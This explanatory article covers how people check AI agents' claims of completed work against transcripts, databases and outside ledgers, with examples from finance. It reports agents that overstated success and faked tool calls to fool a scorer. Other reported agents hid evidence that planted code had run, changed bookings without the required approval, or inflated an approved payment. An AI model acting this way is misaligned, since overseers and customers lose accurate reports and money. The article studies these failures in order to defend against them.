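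The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing most of it properly. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a code repository and reported "Done". But the user's pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project, was linked to a different repository, so the pull request never included the work. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed for an older version, and the build with the fix had not started.

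The transcripts in these two cases show a successful push and a passed health check, with no errors. To find the mismatch, a reader has to check which repository or version each result belongs to.

A transcript also holds only what the tools returned. If a command exits with status 0 without doing its work, as some did in the *RECEIPT* tests, a false report that the work was done will match the transcript. Agents can sometimes tamper with the record, too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

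### Automated checks on reports and transcripts

Few people will read hundreds of tool calls, so the usual solution is to give the transcript to another model and ask whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how well a score separates two groups. Let $x$ be a randomly chosen false success, $y$ a randomly chosen true success, and $s$ the judge's suspicion score:

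$$\text{AUROC} = P(s(x) > s(y)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(x) = s(y))$$

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. A judge that finds every false success more suspicious than every true one scores 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score of any judge, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. With the whole transcript, it scored 0.58. Adding the benchmark's task specification to the prompt raised that only to 0.63, so a lack of information about the task doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

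The judges apparently relied on the agent's confidence. The three judges that Advani examined for this scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent claimed success in its closing message than when it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. A false success always includes a claim of success, so it looks complete to a judge that relies on closing messages.

The best judge scored 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence against judges. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had not completed its task in either group, so even a perfect judge would score about 0.5.

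Simple text classifiers did better. Advani's main classifier counts words and word pairs, gives extra weight to those that appear in few runs, and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. On tau2-bench, it used only the closing message and reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. On AppWorld, it used the sequence of tool calls and reached 0.95, though there it only had to separate false successes from honest failures. The clearest warning sign was a series of calls that read data, followed by a claim of completion.

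The classifier does not check the database. It learns how false successes tend to read in one setting, and this transfers poorly. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, scores recovered to about 0.8.

Advani's figures allow a rough estimate of how the tau2-bench classifier would perform in practice. If 1,000 runs include 70 false successes and the classifier flags the 100 most suspicious runs, about 50 flags will be correct, 50 will be false alarms, and 20 false successes will go unnoticed. The flags would help a company decide which runs to check first, but it could not safely reverse or approve payments based on them.

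Advani also reports that the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same share of runs. That comparison looks unreliable because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would miss most of those if it could flag only 10% of runs. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is a safer comparison.

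Yang and colleagues obtained a much better result from a model. Their FaithDetector gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the transcript up to that point, along with a guide to the kinds of error they had found in the challenged claims. The model then works through the report:

1. It picks out the claims that someone could check.
2. It looks in the transcript for evidence on each claim.
3. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and attaches the evidence and its reasons.

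The researchers measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, and recall $R$, the share of unfaithful claims that the detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, precision for unfaithful claims was 90.9% and recall was 87.0%, for an F1 of 88.9%. F1 for faithful claims was 97.2%, and the average of the two F1 scores (macro-F1) was 93.06%. When GPT-6 Astra received only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them and macro-F1 was 80.42%.

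Three differences between the studies may explain why Advani, by contrast, found that model judges perform poorly. Advani's judges had to infer from a conversation whether a database they couldn't see had ended up in the correct state, which is harder than FaithDetector's task of deciding whether a transcript it can read supports a claim. The models also differ a great deal in ability, since Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but nothing as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Finally, coding sessions are full of test output and file listings that a model can compare with a report, while a customer-service conversation may contain little besides the agent's own messages and a few database replies. Testing GPT-6 Astra on tau2-bench would show how much of the gap comes from the stronger model, but neither study did this.

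Not every model can reliably check claims against a transcript, though. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether SWE-chat logs supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. A human annotator found 63 of 99 such claims unsupported, but the model judged 37 of those 63 to be supported. The researchers discarded the model's judgments and drew no conclusions about how often the claims were true.

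FaithDetector's score also depends on labels that people made from the same transcripts. A false reply from a tool could have misled both the detector and the annotators, and the score would not show it. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The annotators accepted the claim because the command had succeeded and normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file. The study's annotation rules count the claim as supported, so the flag is a false alarm by those rules. Someone worried about silent failures might well want such an alarm for an action like a payment.

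### The world state

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The support agent looks up the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. Microsoft built the ThinkingBox test environment to catch such failures. Its 507 workflows cover retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm.

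Each run starts from a fresh copy of the records. The agent talks to a simulated user, who gives details only when asked, and it can change the records only through the supplied tools. At the end, the test software collects the records through a separate tool that the agent never sees and compares them with the expected result. The agent may take any route to that result, but a missing, wrong or extra change fails the run.

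In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models through every workflow 20 times. For 12 of the models, they then tested whether the failures would have been visible without the database. Most of the 79,853 failed runs looked finished.

| What the failed run looked like | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent signalled completion and asked no question | 84.9% |
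| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| Its last tool reply also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Of all failed runs, 77.6% left a wrong value in some field, 43.3% made a change the task did not call for, and 25.4% lacked a required change. The final database differed from the expected one in 98.95% of them. This figure is high almost by definition, because the database comparison determines most of the verdicts.

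The 67.2% would be lower for someone who read the whole transcript, because an error may come before the last reply. Li and colleagues describe an employee who had read-only access to an admin panel and asked for write access. The transcript includes the tool's refusal, which said that the employee "already has access to this application", but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access. In 96.4% of its failed runs, Claude Opus 5 met a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup and did not recover from it.

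But an alarm on every tool error would go off too often. Claude Opus 5 encountered an average of 1.7 tool errors per run and still passed about two-thirds of its runs, so many successful runs probably contained errors too. Someone reading a transcript has to work out whether the agent recovered from each error, and checking the database is often faster.

An agent's tool calls can also all succeed and still leave the database wrong. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveler who has booked a hotel suite for $1,450 and wants a deluxe room instead. Company policy requires a manager to approve such a change first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveler that the change was done. The transcript shows a series of completed actions, and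 only a reader who knows the policy would see a problem.

The agent broke a rule but reported the room change accurately, so its report matched the world on that point. ThinkingBox catches the fault because it compares the database with the correct result rather than with the agent's claims. Its failure rates therefore don't measure how often agents' claims diverge from the world.

ThinkingBox can miss a false report because, in 477 of the 507 workflows, the test doesn't check what the agent tells the user. An agent that makes the right change but tells the customer the wrong refund amount would pass these tests.

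The final state also may not reveal what happened earlier. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tests agents with a planted file that can run in place of a software module. When the planted code runs, it leaves a marker file behind. One model deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of its task in another, so the final contents of the folder no longer showed that the code had run. The researchers found out by linking the agents' commands to a separate history of changes to the file system. Only 13 of the 62 trials in which the planted code ran ended with a report that mentioned the security problem, and 3 of those reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which it had run 19 times.

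A correct result in one run doesn't guarantee a correct result in the next. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its ThinkingBox runs but completed only 241 of the 507 workflows on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, completed 476 workflows at least once but only 68 every time. A company whose agent passes a test on a refund workflow will still need to check the refunds the agent issues later.

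Those checks will have less information than ThinkingBox, which had the correct final records written down in advance. A company serving real customers rarely has such records. It can look up a refund in the payment system, but it needs something to compare it with, such as the order number, the amount and the time of the request. A closing message like "all set" contains none of these details.

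## Keeping a record that can be checked

An agent or its harness has to list each action with an amount, a date and a reference number before anyone can compare the agent's record with a payment system's. Brokers keep such a list, called a stock record, of the securities they handle. It has a built-in arithmetic check that shows some errors before anyone contacts a bank or depository.

### The stock record

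SEC Rule 17a-3 requires US brokers to keep a stock record, a ledger that covers each security separately and shows the location of all securities held long. When FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, examines brokers, they submit this record as described in its *Stock Record & Allocation Data Filing User Guide*. The submission includes the total long and the total short in each security. Firms must not round the figures, because most of FINRA's automated checks test for exact matches.

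Long entries record who owns the shares, and short entries record where the shares are. The two must add up to the same total because, as the finance training institute NYIF explains, every owner must have a location. Shares that have not arrived yet also need a short entry, which shows who still has to deliver them. For example, if a broker's two customers own 600 and 400 shares of a company, the long entries total 1,000. If the depository holds 900 and a seller still owes the broker 100, the short entries also total 1,000.

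| Long: who owns the shares | | Short: where they are | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 600 | Depository | 900 |
| Customer B | 400 | Due from seller | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | Total | 1,000 |

When the seller delivers, a clerk raises the depository entry to 1,000 and reduces the amount owed to zero. If the clerk forgets the second change, the short side adds up to 1,100 and the record no longer balances.

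*Securities Operations*, a textbook on trade and position management, describes a similar comparison for a firm's own trading. The trading position is what the firm owns as a result of its trades, whether or not they have settled:

$$\text{trading position} = \text{open trades} + \text{settled position}$$

### The same balance for an agent's orders

An agent that buys goods can keep its record in the same form:

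$$\text{ordered} = \text{in transit} + \text{received}$$

Suppose it orders 50 laptops and they arrive in two deliveries.

| Event | Ordered | In transit | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent places the order | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 laptops arrive | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 laptops arrive | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each event changes two figures. If the harness crashes after adding the first 30 laptops to "received" but before subtracting them from "in transit", the right-hand side comes to 80 and the error is obvious. An agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through can also leave it in the middle column instead of guessing "paid" or "failed".

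A balanced record shows only that its entries agree with each other. If the ordering tool returned "success" without placing the order, the record would still balance, showing 50 laptops ordered and 50 in transit when none were on the way. It would also balance if a retry had created a second order that the agent didn't know about. That error would appear only when 100 laptops arrived and "in transit" fell to minus 50. The stock record has the same weakness, since crediting customer A's shares to customer B leaves both totals unchanged. Finding such errors requires comparing the record with someone else's.

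An agent can reduce false entries by being stricter about where they come from. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a ledger that changes only when a tool for reading data returns successfully. After the agent changes something, it must read the new state back before the ledger records it. In the laptop example, the agent would have to look up the order at the supplier, and a false "success" would leave the ledger unchanged. The rule is simple and probably worth adopting for any action that matters, but it can fail if the agent looks too early. The agents that did so in Li's payment experiments charged twice.

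### Logging a prediction before acting

An agent that reads the result of its action still has to interpret it, and may take whatever it finds for the result it wanted. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, gives the interpretation to ordinary code, called the Executive:

1. The model proposes a claim about how its environment works and predicts what a particular action will change. It has to use a fixed format.
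2. The Executive writes the prediction to a log that nobody can edit.
3. The model takes the action.
4. The Executive works out what changed, without asking the model.
5. If the change matches the prediction, the claim enters the agent's state as tested. If the prediction fails, the claim loses its standing but stays in the log.

A message saying "done" doesn't change the state. For a payment, the prediction might be that the account balance will fall by $100 and that invoice 17 will change to "paid". If code had checked the state itself before each action, it would also have supplied the opening balance that Lobstar Wilde lost along with its old conversation.

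Arjmandi tested the system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, in 52 runs of 200 to 400 actions each. Neither the system nor the simpler agents used for comparison completed a level. The system also keeps the agent's plan outside the model, in a store that code executes. The main positive result is that when Arjmandi removed this store, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan it would otherwise have followed rose from 0.00 to 1.00. This result comes from one game with three runs per condition, and one of the three runs without the store had no plan to measure against.

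The prediction rule was on throughout the experiment, so the results don't show how many false claims it keeps out. A wrong claim can still pass if the prediction is too loose. For example, a predicted $100 fall in the balance would also occur if the agent paid the wrong supplier. The checking code can also be wrong, as when an early version credited 96 clicks in a single run to the wrong object.

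### Logging the decision before the payment

A harness that logs each payment after making it can crash in between, leaving a payment with no entry. An auditor may also suspect that someone edited the log later. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, addresses both problems with software that records the decision to act before the action happens:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do and the relevant facts, such as a loan payment of €4,000.
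2. Janus checks the declared facts against fixed rules. If a rule calls for approval by a person or another program, Janus logs the question and then the answer.
3. Janus logs its verdict and the grounds for it, and waits until the entry is safely stored.
4. The payment goes ahead only if the verdict allows it.

Each log entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The hash $h_i$ of entry $i$ depends on the hash of the entry before it:

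$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ p_i,\ m_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $p_i$ is the hash of the entry's content and $m_i$ is its header, which includes the time. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. A forger could recompute them all, so Janus also signs each batch of entries with a private key. An auditor who has the log and the matching public key can check the signatures and recompute every verdict without running the model.

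The log held up well in crash tests. Arslan killed the coordinating process 225 times, at every step of a set of test workflows, and each workflow resumed and reached the same outcome as it would have without the crash. The log was never corrupted during 72 hours of testing in which the program that writes it was killed and restarted 81,033 times. The only loss was in a test that switched from a failed machine to its copy, where 1 of 40 entries that Janus had already acknowledged was missing. Checking a log of 100 million entries took a laptop a little over four minutes. With one to eight workflows running at once, the typical delay per checked step was between 5 and 14 milliseconds.

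A crash during the payment itself can still leave it unclear whether the payment went through. Janus then sends the request again without passing on the identifier that would mark it as a repeat, so the payment service may receive it twice. But the log at least contains an entry for the payment, so someone knows to check it.

Arslan also simulated a lending desk, using a real model, 50 invented loan applications and a limit of €5,000 per loan. A plain agent without Janus received the same model outputs.

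| Test | Loans over the limit that the model approved | Paid by the plain agent | Paid with Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is in the model's prompt and in Janus's rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The limit is only in Janus's rules | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A script approves every application | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The results in the last column follow from the design, because the plain agent had no check on amounts. Arslan points out that a three-line rule would have stopped it too. Janus adds a signed record of why it refused each loan.

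That record is only as accurate as the facts the agent declares. One application was for €40,000 and contained an instruction to output €4,000, which the model followed. When the script approved everything, Janus classified the €4,000 as within the limit and paid it. The log of that payment was complete and correctly signed, but it gave the wrong amount for the request.

The lending test also used the weaker of Janus's two ways of handling a payment, in which the agent's own software makes the payment after Janus approves it. That software could ignore a refusal and pay anyway. In the stronger version, Janus sits between the agent and the payment tool and holds the request itself.

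While preparing the experiment, Arslan also found that an agent could ask a person to approve an amount of 100, change the request to 1,000,000 while waiting, and use the approval for the larger amount. Janus's audit missed the change because it checked one verdict at a time, and each was correct given the facts recorded with it. Janus now ties each approval to the exact request, although Arslan had to close five ways around the first fix. Whoever holds the signing key can still write a false history that passes every check.

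### Recording what changes between actions

A log of actions doesn't show that a summary dropped an instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness write a record whenever it moves information from one place to another, and identifies eight such transfers. Five of them are reading a tool's output, assembling the prompt, saving something to memory, taking an action and passing work to a subagent. During the other three, a record can change without anyone noticing.

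| Transfer | What the harness records |
|---|---|
| Compaction of the context | Which identifiers and user constraints the summary kept or dropped, and where to find the full transcript |
| Consolidation, which merges old memories | The sources of each merged entry, how much authority they had, and which entries it replaces |
| Rollback, which undoes failed steps | Which versions of the files, transcript and memory the harness restored, and whether the model's server was reset too |

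The server running the model caches its processing of earlier text to save time. If the harness deletes a failed step from the conversation but the cache remains, the deleted text can still influence the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which deleted text changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases.

For compaction, the checks would run like this:

1. The harness lists the identifiers in the conversation and the constraints in the user's own messages, such as "never pay more than $500".
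2. The model writes the summary.
3. Code searches the summary for each identifier. A model checks each constraint, because the summary may have reworded it.
4. If a constraint is missing, a fixed rule blocks the summary or repairs it.
5. The harness adds the results to a hash-chained log that the agent cannot edit.

Shah and Kathrotia built the system and tested it on 240 scripted sequences of steps. Half contained a planted fault, such as a dropped constraint, an old approval reused after a rollback, or a memory that had lost the limits its source placed on it.

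| Type of record | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| A standard format for tracing agents | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Transfer records, checked by code alone | 91.7% | 0% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% |

The transfer records also identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty sequences. Without the links from each piece of text to its sources, that fell to 48.3%. The checks done by code typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond each, and a record averaged about 500 bytes. Checking reworded constraints takes more compute because it needs an extra call to a model.

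These detection rates overstate the method's performance, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal. A log of tool calls could hardly have caught a bad summary. Shah and Kathrotia say that the system still needs wider testing with live models. So far, the results show that the records contain enough information to trace these faults and that keeping them adds little overhead.

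### Outdated facts that are still in the context

An agent can also use outdated facts when the current ones are in its context. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, with all the evidence in the prompt. It got 36 wrong, and judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of those it had relied on an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators who checked a sample of such failures put fewer in this category, so 16 is probably an upper limit.

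In one conversation, a user mentions a 1-gallon fish tank once, then a 5-gallon tank, and then discusses a new 20-gallon tank at length. The user later asks how many tanks there are, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid" (the 1-gallon tank). The model answers two, but a record with one line per tank would have given the correct count of three.

The researchers built a memory system, StateMem, that keeps something like such a ledger:

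1. After each message, a model writes any new facts as separate entries and links each one to the entries it depends on.
2. When a fact changes, the system marks the old entry as superseded. The entry stays in storage for auditing, but the model no longer sees it when answering.
3. Code follows the links and flags every entry that depended on the old fact. If an order grows from 50 laptops to 80, for example, the shipping cost worked out for 50 needs another look.
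4. The model answers from the current entries and their flags.

On 322 test questions about facts that change, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36.3% correctly with StateMem, 20.5% with the best alternative, and 14.9% with the whole conversation in its context. With a smaller Qwen model, StateMem scored 23.3%, about the same as the best alternative at 22.4%.

Marking old entries as superseded seems to account for most of the improvement. On DeepSeek, it raised accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%. The flags for dependent entries helped with some kinds of question and hurt with others, and removing them raised the overall score slightly, to 37.3%. Fan and colleagues regard StateMem's lead as an upper bound because they designed the test questions around the errors the system tries to prevent. Even so, StateMem got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong.

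A simpler method did better when the conversation fit in the context. Before answering, the model writes out the history of each relevant value in order and applies a few rules, such as that later values replace earlier ones. On 60 of the test questions, this improved six existing memory and retrieval systems by 32 to 67 percentage points. Part of the gain came from the extra writing alone. The improvement was 15 to 32 points over a control in which the model wrote about as much but without the histories or rules. On a more general memory test, the histories and rules made little difference to DeepSeek, so stronger models may need them less.

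These tests all use questions about conversations, and none involves an agent that makes payments or places orders. They still suggest that an agent's ledger should mark which entries are current, because otherwise the model has to work that out from the complete history in its context each time.

### How well double-entry records transfer to agents

Double entry works for shares because some account always holds each share, so one that leaves an account has to arrive in another. The same is true of money, laptops, plane tickets and software licences. An agent that handles such things can use a stock record with little change, and probably should, since the arithmetic takes almost no computation and catches half-finished updates immediately. The harness should make the entries from what it reads in the outside system, because a model that writes both sides can make them agree even when they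 are wrong.

Checking that totals balance works much less well for messages and documents. An agent could record that it wrote 12 emails to suppliers, sent 10 and kept 2 as drafts. The numbers balance even if one of the emails quotes the wrong price. Copying a document leaves the original in place, and editing one changes its meaning without moving any quantity from one column to another. A hash will show whether the text has changed since the agent recorded it, but not whether the text was right.

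The agent can copy specific details from a message into the ledger, such as the amount, the date and the recipient, but the entry will be wrong if those details are misread. In the lending test, the model misread a request for €40,000 as €4,000 before any check began.

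## Matching the agent's record against an outside record

An outside record is another system's or party's account of the agent's effects, such as a payment processor's list of refunds. Comparing it with the agent's ledger can reveal false entries that checking the ledger's own arithmetic misses. Similarly, securities firms confirm the terms of each trade with the other side before it settles, and afterwards they reconcile their books with the records of the institutions that hold their securities and cash.

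### Confirming the terms of a trade

Suppose a fund manager buys 10,000 shares through a broker on behalf of two clients. The manager tells the broker how to divide the shares between the clients, which is called allocation. The broker sends back a confirmation with the trade details, and the manager or its custodian bank affirms it by agreeing to those details. The SEC describes these messages in the Federal Register (2023) as necessary to ensure the accuracy of the trade being settled. If the broker has recorded 1,000 shares by mistake, the two sides can correct the number before any money moves.

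US share trades settle on the next business day, so there is little time to allocate, confirm and affirm them. SEC Rule 15c6-2 (*Same-day allocation, confirmation, and affirmation*, eCFR) requires brokers to have contracts or written procedures for finishing this process by the end of the trade date. Brokers that rely on procedures must also set target times, describe how they investigate discrepancies, and measure how many trades they complete on time.

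An agent often gets much less than a confirmation. A reply of "success" acknowledges a request without repeating its terms, so the agent has nothing to compare with what it asked for. If the reply lists the order number, amount, currency and recipient as executed, the harness can check each one. In their study of altered shell commands, Yang and colleagues define the error that such a check would catch. A call $c$ denotes an action $a(c)$, the receiver executes $r(c)$, and the call has changed on the way if

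$$r(c) \neq a(c)$$

Even a detailed reply is a weaker check than a trade confirmation. The broker and the fund manager each write down what they agreed, so there are two separate accounts, but a payment processor takes the amount from the agent's request. If the agent misreads a $25 refund as $250, the processor will confirm $250 and the two records will match. Finding that error requires comparing the records with a statement of what the agent was supposed to do.

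### Reconciling transactions, positions and cash

Under the definition in CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, published by a committee of central banks, the two records must come from different entities. Comparing an agent's notes with its final report would therefore not count as reconciliation, since the agent wrote both. (How to obtain a record that the agent has not influenced is a separate problem.)

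skills.sh's *Reconciliation*, a file of instructions for AI tools, describes how firms usually reconcile transactions, positions and cash. The last column of the table adds an equivalent for an agent that issues refunds.

| Reconciliation | What the firm compares | Differences it accepts | Equivalent for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Each trade, by security, quantity, price and dates | Unmatched items on either side are breaks | Each refund, by order number, amount and date |
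| Positions | The number of shares in each account | None | The total refunded on each order |
| Cash | The balance of each account | Often $0.50 to $5 for rounding | The total paid out |

The file is not an official standard, and firms' practices vary, but regulators ask for position reconciliation. In *Chapter 3*, the Central Bank of Ireland tells investment firms to compare their own figure for the financial instruments in each client account at a third party with the third party's statement, as of a date the firm specifies.

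Position checks are still useful when transactions are reconciled, because today's transactions can all match the outside record while the opening balance is wrong. That error then carries over into every later balance. For example, Lobstar Wilde's purchase of tokens was genuine, but the agent had lost track of the 52 million it already owned. Position checks show that a total is wrong, but not which transaction caused the error.

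### The matching algorithm

ISDA's *Portfolio Reconciliation, Dispute Management and Reporting Suggested Operational Practice* (2022) sets out how two firms should compare their lists of derivatives trades. ISDA is the trade association for the derivatives market. Its advice covers more complicated contracts than refunds, but much of it also works for an agent's ledger:

1. **Put both files into the same form.** Both lists should cover the same accounts and stop at the same moment. ISDA uses the close of the previous business day. For an agent, this step may include converting cents to dollars and both clocks to one time zone. Otherwise, a refund sent just before midnight can look like a break when it is only on the next day's list.
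2. **Match on a unique identifier.** Each trade should have a transaction identifier that both firms use, along with each firm's internal number. When the program finds the same identifier in both files, it pairs the two items and crosses both off, so that neither can match anything else.
3. **Compare the other details within set tolerances.** A pair with the same identifier but different amounts is a break, unless the difference is small enough to accept. If an item has no shared identifier, the program can look for one with the same customer, amount and date.
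4. **Match one item to several.** A $60 refund may appear at the processor as $40 to a card and $20 to a gift card. Contracts with several parts cause the same problem, and ISDA recommends giving all the parts a common group number.
5. **List everything left over as a break.** The list has to include items from both files.

A group number matters in step 4 because a program that searches for any combination with the right total can find one by accident. Twenty unmatched items can form more than a million groups of two or more. Some of those groups will probably add up to the target amount even if their payments are unrelated.

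### A refund paid twice and a refund never paid

Suppose an agent issues five refunds, and the processor's list for the same day also has five.

| Agent's ledger | Amount | Processor's list | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $40 | R1 | $40 |
| R2 | $25 | R2 | $25 |
| R3 | $60 | R2 | $25 |
| R4 | $25 | R3 | $60 |
| R5 | $30 | R5 | $30 |
| Total | $180 | Total | $180 |

According to the processor, R2 went out twice and R4 never did. Several reasonable checks miss one or both of these errors.

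| Check | What it shows | R2 paid twice | R4 never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the refunds | Five in each record | Missed | Missed |
| Add up the amounts | $180 in each record | Missed | Missed |
| Sort and compare the amounts | $25, $25, $30, $40 and $60 in each | Missed | Missed |
| Look up each processor entry in the ledger | Every refund number is there | Missed | Missed |
| Look up each ledger entry at the processor | R4 is absent | Missed | Found |
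| Total the refunds for each number | R2: $25 against $50. R4: $25 against $0 | Found | Found |
| Match the entries one to one by number | One entry left over in each record | Found | Found |

An agent checking its own work will probably look up each refund it remembers sending. It would find that R4 is missing, and perhaps send it, but the customer who received R2 twice would keep the extra $25.

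The matching algorithm finds both errors. Step 2 pairs R1, R3 and R5, and pairs the ledger's R2 with one of the processor's two entries. The amounts in all four pairs agree, so step 3 finds nothing further. R4 remains in the ledger and the other R2 remains on the processor's list. Neither is part of a group, so step 5 reports two breaks:

| Break | In the agent's ledger | On the processor's list |
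|---|---|---|
| R4 | $25 | nothing |
| R2, second entry | nothing | $25 |

Step 3 should match leftover items on amount and date only when at least one of them has no identifier. The two leftover items here have the same amount and date, so a program without that restriction would pair them and report that the records agree. A manager who sees only the net value of the breaks would also miss them, since $25 too much and $25 too little add up to zero.

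The processor may have paid R4 to the right customer but filed it under R2's number, which would also cause two breaks. ISDA notes that a trade booked to the wrong legal entity similarly causes two differences, one at the entity that has the trade and one at the entity that should have it. Looking up which cards received the money would show whether the processor paid the wrong customer or only misfiled the payment, before anyone tries to correct the payments.

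### Giving both records the same identifier

This example depends on both records using the same refund numbers. An agent can often arrange this by sending an idempotency key, a reference that lets a service recognize a repeated request. A service that supports these keys carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result if it receives the key again. If the processor also shows the key in its list of refunds, step 2 of the matching becomes easy.

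Keys also prevent many duplicates. Of the simulated services Li used, only the billing service and one social platform originally accepted keys. When Li made keys available for every action that a repeat could duplicate, agents attached them in 98% of the runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Some of these runs tested retries sent while the first request was still on its way. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Where the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused one. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

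The harness can create the keys so that the agent doesn't have to. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key $k$ from the action itself:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time bucket})$$

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the interval in which the agent acts. If the payloads for R2 and R4 contained only a customer and an amount, and both refunds were for the same customer, they could get the same key, and the processor would ignore the second as a repeat. Including the order number in the payload prevents this. The harness should also reuse the first key when it retries a request, because a key recomputed in the next time bucket would be different, and the processor could pay again.

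### Comparing approved changes with observed changes

A payment processor's list of refunds contains only refunds, so it can't show what else an agent changed. An agent's action may change something that nobody thought to check, as happened in the reports of file misuse.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that compares everything an action changed with everything the application had approved. In its example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid. A database trigger, code that runs automatically when a table changes, also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The database returns success, and rereading the invoice shows the expected status, "paid", but not the notification, which is in another table.

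EffectMatch describes both sides as multisets, which are collections that count repeated items. The multiset $A$ contains the approved changes:

$$A = \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \rightarrow \text{paid}\}$$

The multiset $E$ contains the changes that the action actually made:

$$E = \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \rightarrow \text{paid},\ \text{insert notification for 4711}\}$$

The comparison has three possible outcomes:

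$$\text{Outcome}(A, E) = \begin{cases} \text{EXACT} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E = A \\ \text{DIVERGED} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A \\ \text{INDETERMINATE} & \text{if nobody can establish that } E \text{ is complete} \end{cases}$$

The invoice update is DIVERGED because $E$ contains an extra item. In the refund example, taking the five intended refunds as $A$ and the processor's complete list as $E$ gives

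$$A - E = \{\text{R4: \$25}\} \qquad E - A = \{\text{R2: \$25}\}$$

These are the same two breaks that one-to-one matching found. Ordinary sets would keep only one copy of R2 and lose the duplicate payment.

If the processor's list may be missing its latest entries, the outcome is INDETERMINATE. That makes sense for R4, because the refund could still appear, but a late entry cannot remove the second R2. Someone reconciling refunds may therefore want to act on an excess payment immediately, despite the formal outcome.

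Whoever sets up the comparison must also decide what counts as a change. If $A$ and $E$ list only the table and the type of operation, two imports of 200 customers look identical even when one has a wrong name. If they list only net changes, they omit any change that was later reversed. A comparison of final states would miss a double charge that the agent later refunded. Li counted such a charge as a duplicate because the customer had still been charged twice.

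### How EffectMatch collects the changes

A comparison can return EXACT only if $E$ is complete, so much of EffectMatch is designed to establish this. For an update in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, it works like this:

1. The application states the approved changes. The agent is not allowed to supply $A$ or $E$, because it would then be vouching for its own work.
2. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If someone blocks the supplier after approving the invoice, the old approval stops working.
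3. It checks every route by which the action could make a lasting change, such as a trigger or a network connection. Each route must be either monitored or blocked, and EffectMatch refuses to run the action if it finds one that is neither.
4. It runs the action inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. Recording code on the monitored tables logs each write, including those made by triggers.
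5. It compares $E$ with $A$. If they match, it repeats the safety checks and saves the changes. Otherwise it undoes them all.
6. It stores the decision where later processes can read it, and they must not continue without an EXACT result.

For invoice 4711, EffectMatch undoes both writes. The invoice returns to "pending", the notification disappears, and work that depends on the payment does not start.

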